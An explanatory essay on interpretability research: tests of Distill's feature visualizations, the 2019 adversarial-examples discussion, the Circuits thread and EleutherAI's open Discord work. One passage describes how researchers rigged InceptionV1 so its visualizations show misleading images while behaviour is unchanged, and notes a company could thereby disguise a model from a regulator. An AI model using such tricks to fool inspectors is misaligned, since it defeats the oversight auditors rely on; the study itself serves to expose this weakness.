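| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
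| Photographs and synthetic images together | not tested | 66–67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | not tested | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Even without reference images, a person could have been right about 63% of the time by always keeping the main object uncovered. Showing photographs and synthetic images together, another common practice in Distill, was not measurably better than showing either alone. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online workers, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

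Synthetic images could still have a small advantage, since the uncertainty was about 4 percentage points either way. The evidence against them is also weaker because a square of fixed size can't cover an oddly shaped feature precisely, and because accuracy varied a great deal between neurons. Still, supporters had described the ability to isolate causes as the special strength of these images, and a test designed to detect that ability did not detect it.

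Olah answered questions about the method on Distill's open Slack server for the first study, and Schubert did the same for the second.

Some of the 82% and 92% accuracy in the Tübingen study may have come from participants ruling out the wrong answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs on two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other, apparently because people could still use the least activating images to eliminate the wrong answer. Elimination probably doesn't explain why photographs helped more than synthetic images, since Borowski and colleagues also ran versions without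 the least activating images. When shown a single strongly activating image, participants scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image.

Better images may also help more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the covered-photograph task with 174 people that included a newer method called MACO. MACO sets the amounts of coarse and fine detail in the image to match a typical photograph and optimizes only the arrangement. The choice of visualization method significantly affected how often people answered correctly. But the neurons came from the output layer, where each one stands for a known class, so the result may not carry over to the hidden neurons that interested Distill's authors most.

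All these participants looked at fixed pictures, so the experiments tested the images that went into Distill's figures but not whether hovering, clicking or zooming helped readers understand a network.

### How the images can mislead

Adebayo and colleagues had shown that some saliency maps barely depend on what a network has learned. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for similar problems in feature visualization. They called a method unreliable if someone can change a neuron's visualization without changing how the neuron behaves on relevant test images.

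They first built a deliberately misleading circuit in InceptionV1. They took one neuron that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during feature visualization. The task is easy because those images start as noise and never look quite natural. The circuit passes on the feather signal when the classifier detects a photograph, and the doughnut signal otherwise. The neuron at the end therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut.

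The team could make neurons' visualizations show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. When they altered every visualization in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, they made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

Researchers are unlikely to do this to their own models, but a company might do it to disguise a model from an outside inspector, such as a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization is not a reliable tool for such audits.

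Their next test matters more for ordinary research because it used an unaltered InceptionV1. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. The team scored this similarity in each layer, with 1 set to the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 to the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. On average, their activations there were no more similar to those of photographs from the right class than to those of photographs from other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

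Some difference is harmless, since a synthetic image can have odd colours or textures and still show the right object. But the mismatch extended into layers that, according to Distill's own articles, respond to parts of objects. The test shows that an image can be easy to recognize and still activate the network in an unusual way. It covered only output neurons and one version of the method, so the result may not hold for images of hidden neurons.

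Geirhos and colleagues also asked what feature visualization could guarantee even if it worked perfectly. At best, it finds the image with the highest activation and, run in reverse, the image with the lowest. Suppose these activations are 1 and 0. Someone who predicts 0.5 for every other image will never be wrong by more than 0.5. The team proved that no cleverer rule based on the two extreme images can guarantee anything better. For any rule D and any neuron, there is another possible neuron f with the same two extreme images for which

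max over x of |f(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

Two neurons could both respond most strongly to the same picture of a dog but have activations of 0.9 and 0.1 for cats. Someone who sees only the dog picture can't tell which neuron is which. The result holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler kinds of functions. It fails only when someone already knows a lot about the function, for example that it is constant.

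This proof sets a very high standard because it concerns guarantees for every possible input, including meaningless noise. It shows that an image alone can't establish what a neuron does, however good the method gets, but it doesn't show that the images are usually wrong. Real neurons are not chosen to mislead researchers, and the participants in Tübingen made fairly good predictions about real photographs.

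### The case for using the images anyway

Distill articles had anticipated part of this criticism. One stated in 2017 that feature visualization by itself would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* has a section on whether readers should trust its interfaces. It warns that a neuron may not mean the same thing in every photograph, and that the estimates of each neuron's contribution may be wrong.

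The authors said they had checked what neurons respond to by looking at photographs across the whole range of activations and by making diverse images to look for other meanings. They found many neurons with a clear meaning and many without one. They also argued that thinking of a neuron as a floppy-ear detector can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. They thought their estimates of how layers affect each other were sound for neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they relied mostly on their own experience, which is weak support for an interface meant to help other people decide whether to trust a model.

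The later Distill work on circuits addressed the problem better because it combined images with other evidence. A claim that a neuron detects curves is much harder to dismiss when rotated photographs and hand-set weights also support it. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree with this approach. They consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis. For example, the atlas suggested the idea about the baseball and the whale, which few people would have thought of, and testing it on photographs showed how often it held.

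The original successes may also have depended partly on InceptionV1. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues used it partly because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they didn't know why. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that on several more recent networks, both Distill's method and MACO tend to produce repetitive patterns that are hard to interpret. Their alternative makes an image whose activations in a few layers have about the same distribution as those of real photographs, rather than seeking the highest activation. A pattern therefore can't cover the whole image unless it does so in photographs too.

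These images are easier to recognize, and Görgün and colleagues report that they also did better in measurements and a user study. But they depend partly on photographs, and independence from photographs had been the original argument for synthetic images. If birds often appear on grass, an image matched to photographs of birds may include grass even when the neuron responds only to beaks. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to activations that are relevant to the chosen neuron.

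Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice. They studied six vision transformers, which are transformer models for images, and used sparse autoencoders to find features that are easier to interpret than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions drawn from a large set. Participants saw a synthetic image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active in each photograph. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words.

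The team analysed answers from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for finding the right spot ranged from 71 to 86, depending on the model, so the displays helped people understand many features. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People felt surest when describing the features of a model called DINOv2, but they scored lowest on finding the right spot for that model, and their descriptions of its features agreed least. Because everyone saw the synthetic images, photographs and heatmaps together, the study can't show how much the synthetic images contributed.

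## How did outsiders take part in Distill as critics and collaborators?

Distill tried two formats that let people outside a research team do more than review its drafts. For a discussion article in August 2019, the editors invited researchers to publish comments on somebody else's paper, alongside the authors' replies. These critics spent up to several weeks rerunning the paper's experiments and designing new ones. The Circuits thread, which began in March 2020, was a growing collection of short articles about the inside of neural networks, with a chat channel that anyone could join. Hundreds of people joined the chat, but the thread attracted only two outside authors.

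### The paper on adversarial examples

On 6 May 2019, Andrew Ilyas and five colleagues at MIT released *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a classifier, usually too slightly for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the alterations work because classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see but that do help to identify objects. Many researchers saw the resulting errors instead as a defect that better training would remove.

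They called these patterns non-robust features. In their definition, which Goh (2019) summarizes in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, a feature is a function f that turns an image x into a number, whether or not any network represents it. If there are two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when y · f(x) is positive on average. Once an attacker can alter the image, the quantity that matters is

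E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)]

Here δ is the alteration, ε is its maximum size and E is the average over images. A robust feature keeps a positive average even if the attacker picks the worst alteration for every image. A useful non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse the prediction.

The main evidence came from an experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The team altered each photograph so that a trained classifier gave a particular wrong answer, then used that answer as the label. To a person, the whole set seemed mislabelled, since a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "plane". Yet a new network trained only on these images did much better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It could hardly have learned to do this from what the pictures visibly showed,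 so Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the invisible alterations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labelled class.

In a second experiment, they built a training set from the internal activations of a network that resists small alterations. Networks trained on this set in the usual way became fairly resistant too.

### How Distill chose the critics

People argued about the paper on social media, on mailing lists and in reading groups. They had reason to want it checked, because researchers in this area have to both attack and defend models, and even careful ones can use a weak attack without noticing. Distill's editors had wanted for several years to try a discussion article. Ferenc Huszár, who discussed other people's papers on his blog, had suggested the idea. Olah and Ludwig Schubert organized the discussion, and Olah edited the comments.

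Distill's editors found some respondents among researchers who were already trying to understand the results, and approached others as experts in the subject. Six people wrote six comments. Gabriel Goh of OpenAI wrote two, Justin Gilmer of Google Brain and Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley wrote one together, and Reiichiro Nakano, Preetum Nakkiran and Eric Wallace wrote one each. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) lists the critics and the original authors together in alphabetical order. Other researchers could also cite each comment separately, so the critics got some academic credit for their work.

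### Goh's test for leaked robust features

In his other comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested a less interesting explanation: the alterations might also have contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features, and the new network might have learned from those.

This could happen in one version of the training set, where the team had picked each wrong label at random. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explained the problem with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the labels are random, the feature initially has no connection with them. But suppose the attack can move it by 0.1 towards the assigned label. A cat then has a value of 1.1 if its label is "cat" and 0.9 if its label is "dog", while a dog has −1.1 or −0.9. With y = +1 for the label "cat", the average of y · f(x) is

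(1.1 − 0.9 + 1.1 − 0.9) / 4 = 0.1

The feature now agrees slightly with the labels, which is enough for a network to learn from.

The team had also made a second version, in which they gave every image in a class the same wrong label. If the "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped, the average in this example is −0.9. The robust feature then strongly indicates the wrong answer, and a small alteration can't reverse that.

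Goh measured the leak with ten features from a linear classifier trained to resist alterations. Each was a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x. An alteration of length ε can change such a sum by at most ε‖w‖, so Goh could prove that the features were robust. He then trained a second linear classifier on the mislabelled images, using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

With random labels, the classifier was right 23.5% of the time, compared with the 88% Goh gives for the original experiment. He concluded that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of those 88 percentage points. With consistent wrong labels, the classifier was right 6.81% of the time, compared with 44% in the original experiment.

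With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time. The robust features therefore added about 13.5 points in the random version and did slightly worse than guessing in the consistent version. Goh called his estimate a weak lower bound because a deep network could extract more than ten weighted sums. The test shows that robust features were available to the original network, but it doesn't measure how much the network used them.

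Goh's comment weakened one of the experiments but did not overturn the paper. He urged caution about the random version but wrote that non-robust features plausibly explained most of the accuracy in the consistent version. Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had designed the consistent version partly because of this problem.

### Nakkiran's examples that don't transfer

An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. The paper could explain transfer, since separately trained networks would learn many of the same useful patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) set out to make adversarial examples without useful patterns, to test whether all adversarial examples depend on them.

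The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the image in small steps to reduce the loss L, which measures how far the network's output is from the chosen wrong answer, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Nakkiran trained ten further networks on the same task and reduced a combined loss instead:

L(f, x, y_wrong) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y_true)

The first term is small when the target network f gives the wrong answer, and the second is small when the ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, still give the right one. A change that relies on something all the networks have learned makes the second term larger, so the attack has to exploit a weakness specific to f.

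Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with consistently wrong labels, shifting each one to the next class. The table shows the results for attacks with a limit on the overall size of the change.

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the target network | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy on the correct labels after training on the altered images | 33.2% | 2.8% |
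| Accuracy on the shifted labels after the same training | 27.3% | 70.8% |

His examples still fooled their target but almost never fooled another network, even one not used to make them. A new network trained on them also learned nothing useful about the correct labels. Pictures that looked like dogs always had the next class's label, so the network learned to give that label to ordinary dogs too. In runs that instead limited the change to each pixel, transfer to another network fell from 52.1% to 0.8%.

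He also built a toy problem in which the images were entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise, and some of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorized nearly all 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, failed after changes of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fully trained network's weakness had come from overfitting, which most researchers would call a bug.

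Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. They listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had not intended to make, though their title had suggested it, and promised to clarify the paper. They still maintained that fixing bugs would not remove all adversarial examples, because standard attacks exploit useful features. Nakkiran agreed that the standard attack finds features, so by the end both sides thought that some adversarial examples are bugs and others exploit features.

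The commenters and authors did not settle what a non-robust feature is. Nakkiran considered the paper's definition empty because, he argued, every dataset has non-robust features under it. Goh's comment on linear models raised a related problem, that a robust, useful feature could become non-robust just by being mixed with a useless one. The authors answered that such mixtures couldn't explain their results, since a network trained on the consistent wrong labels would then learn to connect the useful part with the wrong class. They left a more precise theory for future work.

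### The other comments and the replications

Wallace showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrong labels. He trained new networks on another model's mistakes, and on the labels a model gave to pictures from an unrelated dataset. In both cases, the new networks did well on real test images. The original authors suggested that a mediocre classifier might label a horse on grass as a frog because the picture is green, and that a second network could learn from that mistake to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. They saw Wallace's results as further support for their account, whereas he treated their experiment as one case of a broader effect.

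Gilmer and Hendrycks thought researchers had focused too much on image changes too small to see. They argued that models rely on superficial correlations, which explains both adversarial examples and failures on blurry or otherwise unusual images. The original authors agreed that the field should study a wider range of changes.

Nakano wrote about style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of another picture. It had worked well with an older network called VGG but poorly with newer designs. Nakano found that it also worked with a newer design trained to resist alterations. In response, the authors measured how far a small alteration could change a layer's output, relative to the usual difference between two images. The early layers of VGG were almost as stable as those of the robust network, which may explain why style transfer had worked with VGG.

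Goh and Nakkiran both started out sceptical, but each independently reimplemented the main experiment and got it to work. Nakkiran found that the effect appeared easily under many settings. He also repeated part of the second experiment by training networks on the data the team had released. The discussion article reports no failed replications. The editors wrote that respondents changed their views on non-robust features as they ran experiments, sometimes "back and forth", but didn't say how many did so. The replications are better evidence for the paper than these changes of mind.

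### How this compared with conference review

The same paper also went through ordinary peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that met in December 2019. In its published summary of the reviews, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the conference called it "a very good paper," reported that the reviewers had agreed early on its merits, and asked the authors to make the changes they had promised. The summary is one paragraph long and mentions no replication. Comparing it with the Distill discussion is somewhat unfair, because the full reviews were presumably longer and the reviewers only had to help decide whether to accept the paper. Still, the discussion gave readers a much better idea of which experiments were solid and how far the conclusions went.

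When Distill (2021) announced its hiatus, the editors concluded from this experience that reviewers will spend "orders of magnitude more energy" if a paper really matters to the community and if other researchers will see their review as a scientific contribution. The 2019 discussion fits this claim but is weak evidence for it. The paper was already famous, and some of the respondents would probably have studied it anyway. Its code, models and datasets were also public, which made replication much easier.

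The editors had also chosen the critics themselves. Goh had written for Distill before. He and Nakkiran both listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and Nakkiran thanked Olah for motivating his comment. They were independent of the MIT team, which matters most for the replications, but they had ties to the journal. The editors said in 2019 that they hoped to run more such discussions. In their hiatus announcement, they mentioned only one, among the highlights of the journal's history.

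### The thread and its three claims

A thread was meant for research at an earlier stage. Its articles could be short and exploratory, and Distill would publish them one at a time as the work progressed. The editors wanted to mix them with critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, and to use a chat channel for collaboration and quick feedback. They planned to try two threads before deciding whether the format worked.

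This suited the Circuits project, whose members wanted to go through InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one. Olah and colleagues opened the thread in March 2020 with three claims that they called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and each corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Sometimes a single neuron is enough.
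- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when those networks learn different tasks. The authors called this universality.

Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those are still accepted in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was completely wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

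Universality mattered most for the future of the project. If it holds, researchers can catalogue features once and recognize them in many networks; otherwise they may have to start again with each important model. In 2020 the authors had seen a few similar low-level features in several image classifiers, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

### What the curve articles found

The thread's most detailed work concerned ten curve-detecting neurons in a layer called mixed3b. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team expected to understand them in about a week but spent months. They chose curves because these lie between edges, which researchers already agreed that networks detect, and ears or faces, which were still disputed. Curves are also easy to draw, so the team could control exactly which images they used to test the neurons.

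For one of the ten neurons, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing the activations. The team compared his labels with the activations and found that strong activations came reliably from curves. But the neuron was active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak activations came from images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated.

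The team therefore weighted each level of activation by its size, since a strong activation has more effect on the next layer:

contribution = activation × how often it occurs

The measure multiplies each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 10 that occurs once in a hundred images would count as much as an activation of 1 that occurs ten times. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity, which leaves a lot unexplained for a neuron that supposedly detects only curves. The authors attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and they found the faint curves by visualizing the network's own response. This is plausible, because Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at so many curves. But the argument is slightly circular, because the authors used the network to correct the labels they were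 testing it against.

Drawn curves gave cleaner evidence. Some raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average, and the neuron responded to curves of many sizes and colours as long as they faced roughly the right way. Sharp angles activated it less, but the activation rose as the team rounded them into curves. The experiments also exposed a weakness, as some barely visible changes to a drawing moved the activation by several standard deviations.

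### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The team then looked at how the network builds these neurons. The preceding layer contains simpler curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one per relative position, connects each of them to each of the later ones. If the two detectors face the same way, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron is most active when the earlier one detects a short piece of curve at every point along that arc. If they face opposite ways, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing the wrong way suppresses the later neuron. The whole pattern rotates with the direction that the later neuron responds to most strongly.

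In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to set the weights of a small network by hand instead of training it. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and directions approximately as the learned neurons did.

Many interpretability claims rest on a picture that looks right. This claim led to a working mechanism, which would probably have failed if the team had misunderstood the main idea. The test shows that the proposed algorithm can detect curves, but not that the trained neurons do nothing else. Many smaller connections in InceptionV1 also remained unexplained. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote that they didn't know how much of the explanation might lie in weights too small and numerous to inspect.

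The ten curve detectors did not cover every direction, and the 2020 article explained the gaps partly by "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different directions. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features spread across several neurons and found additional curve detectors that the neuron-by-neuron approach had missed. These filled several of the gaps. The autoencoder separated one double curve neuron mainly into two ordinary curve features and a remaining double one. When Gorton made the autoencoder's activations sparser, the double feature weakened and the two ordinary ones became stronger, which suggests that two features had been sharing the neuron.

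Gorton presented these as early examples, not a systematic survey. They support the idea that features are directions, but also show that researchers who looked only at individual neurons missed part of even the best-studied family in the thread.

### Evidence from other networks

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes image features that are less obvious than curves. It reports 15 neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Later neurons use this contrast as one sign of an object's edge.

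The team found similar neurons in three other networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also checked how several networks build these neurons. In each one, most of the weights came from two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine detail and one for smooth areas, arranged on opposite sides. This is better evidence for universality than matching pictures of single neurons, because the connections match as well. But it covers only one simple feature in a handful of image classifiers, most of them trained on the same photographs, so it is weak evidence about more abstract features or language models.

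### How the open channel worked

The thread's authors organized it through #circuits, a public channel on Distill's server in the team chat service Slack. Anyone could join, comment on the research or suggest an article. A newcomer who didn't know where to start could ask for a small project. The previous authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if those authors disagreed. The first authors all worked at OpenAI, so at the start outsiders needed approval from one company's team to have an article included.

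*Curve Detectors* reported more than 300 people on the Slack when it appeared in 2020, and *Curve Circuits* reported more than 600 by the end of January 2021. Neither figure shows how many of them took part, but the acknowledgements suggest a much smaller group of regulars. Five of the thread's nine articles thank Stefan Sietzen for comments, four of those five also thank Vincent Tjeng, and three thank Humza Iqbal. *Visualizing Weights* credits Iqbal, Tjeng and Kenneth Co with early comments in the channel. The channel gave people like these access to unfinished research, which most industry labs would have discussed only internally.

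Few outsiders became authors. The thread credits nine people. Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh, Chris Olah, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert and Chelsea Voss worked at OpenAI. The two outsiders, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, contributed to one article, *Visualizing Weights*. They wrote a notebook that let readers try its methods in PyTorch, a popular programming framework, while Olah wrote the version for TensorFlow, the framework the team normally used. The article's credits don't show how Egan and Lim joined, but they may well have come through the channel, which offered newcomers small, separate tasks of this kind.

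Lim also wrote Lucent, a PyTorch version of Distill's Lucid library that made the tools easier to use and outlasted the thread. Years later, Gorton, another outsider, used it to make feature visualizations for the 2024 study. While checking Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 against the original, Gorton found small differences that changed the network's behaviour considerably, and submitted a correction. Their work was close to the open collaboration that the founders had wanted, although it happened on GitHub rather than in the thread.

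The team had expected more articles from outsiders. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that Sietzen had developed many of their ideas further and that they looked forward to his work in future articles, but he is not among the thread's nine authors.

### The commentary that didn't appear

The thread closed with nine articles and no separate commentary, although the editors had promised critical comments from experts. Experts did criticize the work, but mostly before publication. Olah and colleagues thanked neuroscientists for pointing out weaknesses in the team's methods. In 2019 Brian Wandell pressed the team to use tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as one property of the image varies, and to study neurons in families. Both ideas became central to the curve articles. The criticism improved the research, but readers can't see the original objections or judge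 whether the team answered all of them.

The editors don't explain the missing commentary in their hiatus announcement, but the exhaustion they describe there may be one reason for it. Somebody had to find willing experts, edit their comments and organize replies. By July 2021 the volunteer editors were burnt out, and they offered to publish further commentary only "in limited cases".

Critics also had less reason to volunteer than in 2019. Ilyas and colleagues had made a surprising claim about a problem that many researchers were already working on, and a critic could test it with a few training runs. The Circuits team made careful claims about small groups of neurons in an old image classifier. A sceptic who spent weeks checking a curve detector might have shown only that one neuron sometimes responds to something else. The larger claims, that most features are understandable and that circuits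 recur across networks, would have been worth attacking, but they were too broad for one short comment to settle.

The announcement allowed existing threads to continue, but the Circuits thread published nothing after April 2021, so there were no further articles to plan in #circuits. Several of the thread's authors later resumed the work at Anthropic.

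## What did public Discord and Slack servers add?

People who joined Distill's #circuits channel could comment on research led by a team at OpenAI. EleutherAI was a group of volunteers with no company team leading it. They came together on Discord in July 2020 and planned and discussed their research in channels that anyone could read. They set out to copy OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and by late 2022 much of their effort was going into interpretability.

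### How EleutherAI worked

EleutherAI began with a half-serious remark on somebody else's Discord server. According to its *FAQ*, Connor Leahy posted a paper there on 3 July 2020 and proposed giving OpenAI "a run for their money". Leo Gao replied, "this but unironically". Leahy, Gao and Sid Black soon opened their own server. Leahy had free access to Google's specialized AI chips, and the pandemic was at its height. EleutherAI (2021) admitted that the founders hadn't expected to get very far.

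Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe how the server worked two years later. Anyone could join, and anyone who felt like a member counted as one. Some channels were for general discussion and others for particular projects. Only a few were private, for administration and moderation. Members rarely used voice or video calls, so almost everything they discussed stayed on the server in writing. Phang and colleagues compare the server to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to people working.

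An EleutherAI project usually began with a conversation about a new paper or an unexpected result. One person ran a first experiment alone, then recruited volunteers if others were interested. Once the plan was clear enough, the group could ask for computing power and sometimes a channel of its own. Other members read these channels like a newsletter and occasionally helped fix a problem. Each project still had a leader and a few core contributors, and the FAQ included a request that newcomers talk to them first.

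CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the computing power for EleutherAI's largest model. In return, the group promised to thank the company prominently, work on a smaller version of the model and publish the weights.

Phang and colleagues believed that no other major AI lab worked mainly in public. BigScience, a large collaboration that also trained an open language model, used an invitation-only Slack. LAION, which built open image datasets, had a public Discord server but did much of its research on a second, private one. This comparison comes from EleutherAI itself, but the differences it describes are concrete.

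Work done in public can still go mostly unnoticed. In late 2021, members left the training records of their 20-billion-parameter model on a public web page without announcing it, because they were curious who would notice. As far as they could tell, the first person to notice was an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, whom everyone else there ignored. Other users didn't find the page again for more than a week.

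### Why interpretability researchers needed open models

Researchers need a model's activations to train a probe, and they also need its weights to compute a gradient or test a circuit. Companies that offer a language model only through a web interface return its text, sometimes with a few probabilities, so outsiders can study how the model behaves but can't use most of the methods interpretability researchers rely on.

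EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued for publishing large models because access to the model itself is "critical for work on model interpretability" and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. To the worry that criminals or propagandists would use the same weights, EleutherAI's members replied that the GPT-3 paper had already done more than 99% of the damage by showing that such a model was possible, and that well-funded groups would build their own anyway. The 99% is a guess, and the argument works only for models close to what others already have. The members accepted this limit and wrote that they would not release a model of truly unprecedented size.

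EleutherAI published models of up to 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, one of 6 billion that June, and one of 20 billion in February 2022. Its most useful release for interpretability was probably Pythia, in December 2022, a family of models with tens of millions to about 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI also published copies of each model saved during training and the order in which the model saw its data, so researchers could study how a behaviour develops.

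In its second retrospective, EleutherAI reported that two papers cited Pythia within a week and that a dozen people wrote to say how pleased they were. The group had earlier offered partly trained copies of its 20-billion-parameter model to anyone who asked, but received no serious requests. Model size may explain much of the difference, since a graduate student can run a small Pythia model on one ordinary graphics card.

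Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, later told a US Senate forum that hundreds of researchers had used the group's models to study how language models behave. *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* was also a request for public funding, so it is advocacy as well as testimony. Outside EleutherAI, Bucknall and Trager (2023) wrote in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that closed releases make it hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety research.

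However, a company can publish a model's weights and keep its discussions private. By the end of 2022, several organizations had published models at least as large as EleutherAI's. EleutherAI's members felt they were no longer needed to train models, which left them free to study models instead.

### What members gained and what it cost them

Phang and colleagues list several unexpected benefits. Discord is associated with video games, and the tone was light, so researchers felt comfortable sharing half-tested guesses, details of their code, and failed experiments. Papers often leave out these failures, so other people waste time repeating them.

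The written record helped people in different time zones work together, and newcomers could search it to see how a project had developed. Phang and colleagues also describe people with little background in computer science who became core contributors or even led projects within weeks. They call this evidence anecdotal and don't say how many people did this, or how many others tried and gave up. All five belonged to EleutherAI, and people who had left disappointed might have described its server differently.

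They acknowledge several drawbacks. Volunteers joined projects enthusiastically, then contributed less over time, or delivered their part late or not at all. Better-funded groups could read an idea in a public channel and publish it first without giving credit. Members sometimes cited their own tweets to show that they'd had an idea earlier, which didn't always help, but they decided that the benefits outweighed the loss. They could think carefully before releasing a model, but they had no way to screen everyday discussions for dangerous information, so they relied on each participant's judgment.

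The group's history gives evidence of the first of these drawbacks. Between April and July 2022, after the release of the 20-billion-parameter model, the server became so quiet that members wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Gao had gone to OpenAI. Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, an alignment research company that keeps its results private by default. According to the retrospective, Biderman concluded that it was extremely hard to keep unpaid volunteers once they had learned skills that companies would pay very large salaries for. This account deserves more trust than the list of benefits because an organization has little reason to invent an unflattering story about itself.

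Interpretability helped revive the server. Biderman thought people came to be around active researchers and would return if they could see research happening. That summer, Biderman opened the #interpretability-over-time channel for the Pythia project and persuaded two other researchers to run projects on the server. Nora Belrose joined after hearing about the channel from a friend. Belrose took over the "tuned lens", a stalled project to read out what a language model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer, and developed it into several new lines of research. Belrose wrote that this would have been impossible without EleutherAI's computers and volunteers. Soon nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers, and the group had to add channels.

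Funding also helped the revival. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, supported it, and Biderman helped contributors find funding to work part-time. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute and promised to keep the server open. It explained in the announcement that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour week, and that more than twenty of them were now doing research full-time. The revival therefore doesn't show that volunteers can sustain this kind of research for long.

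### Smaller servers for interpretability

EleutherAI let anyone join its server but did not try to teach beginners the basics. As early as October 2020, it used its FAQ to tell beginners they were welcome to "lurk" and to talk about subjects they knew, but should look elsewhere for introductory material.

In early 2023 an organizer set up a separate Discord server for people who wanted to start small interpretability projects. The announcement, *Creating a Discord server for Mechanistic Interpretability Projects*, discusses AI Safety Camp, where teams of volunteers work on proposed projects. At the latest camp, 46 people had chosen the same project as their first choice, a study of how transformers search for solutions. One of the camp's organizers thought a shortage of proposals was a main reason the camp turned people away. The new server was meant to let those people form teams without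 waiting for a place. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, had already published a list of 200 open problems they could choose from.

A reader asked the organizer why they didn't use EleutherAI's server, which the reader said had over 22,000 members. The organizer replied that small projects of this kind weren't happening there and that beginners couldn't ask basic questions. Another commenter thought such projects needed a smaller, more dedicated community.

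The 46 first choices show a lot of interest in one project that already had a leader, but they are weaker evidence that people would start their own projects. The organizer seemed aware of this. The announcement includes one ready-made project, on models that learn from records of another model's training, and the organizer planned to count the server as a success if it led to even a few projects that would not have happened otherwise.

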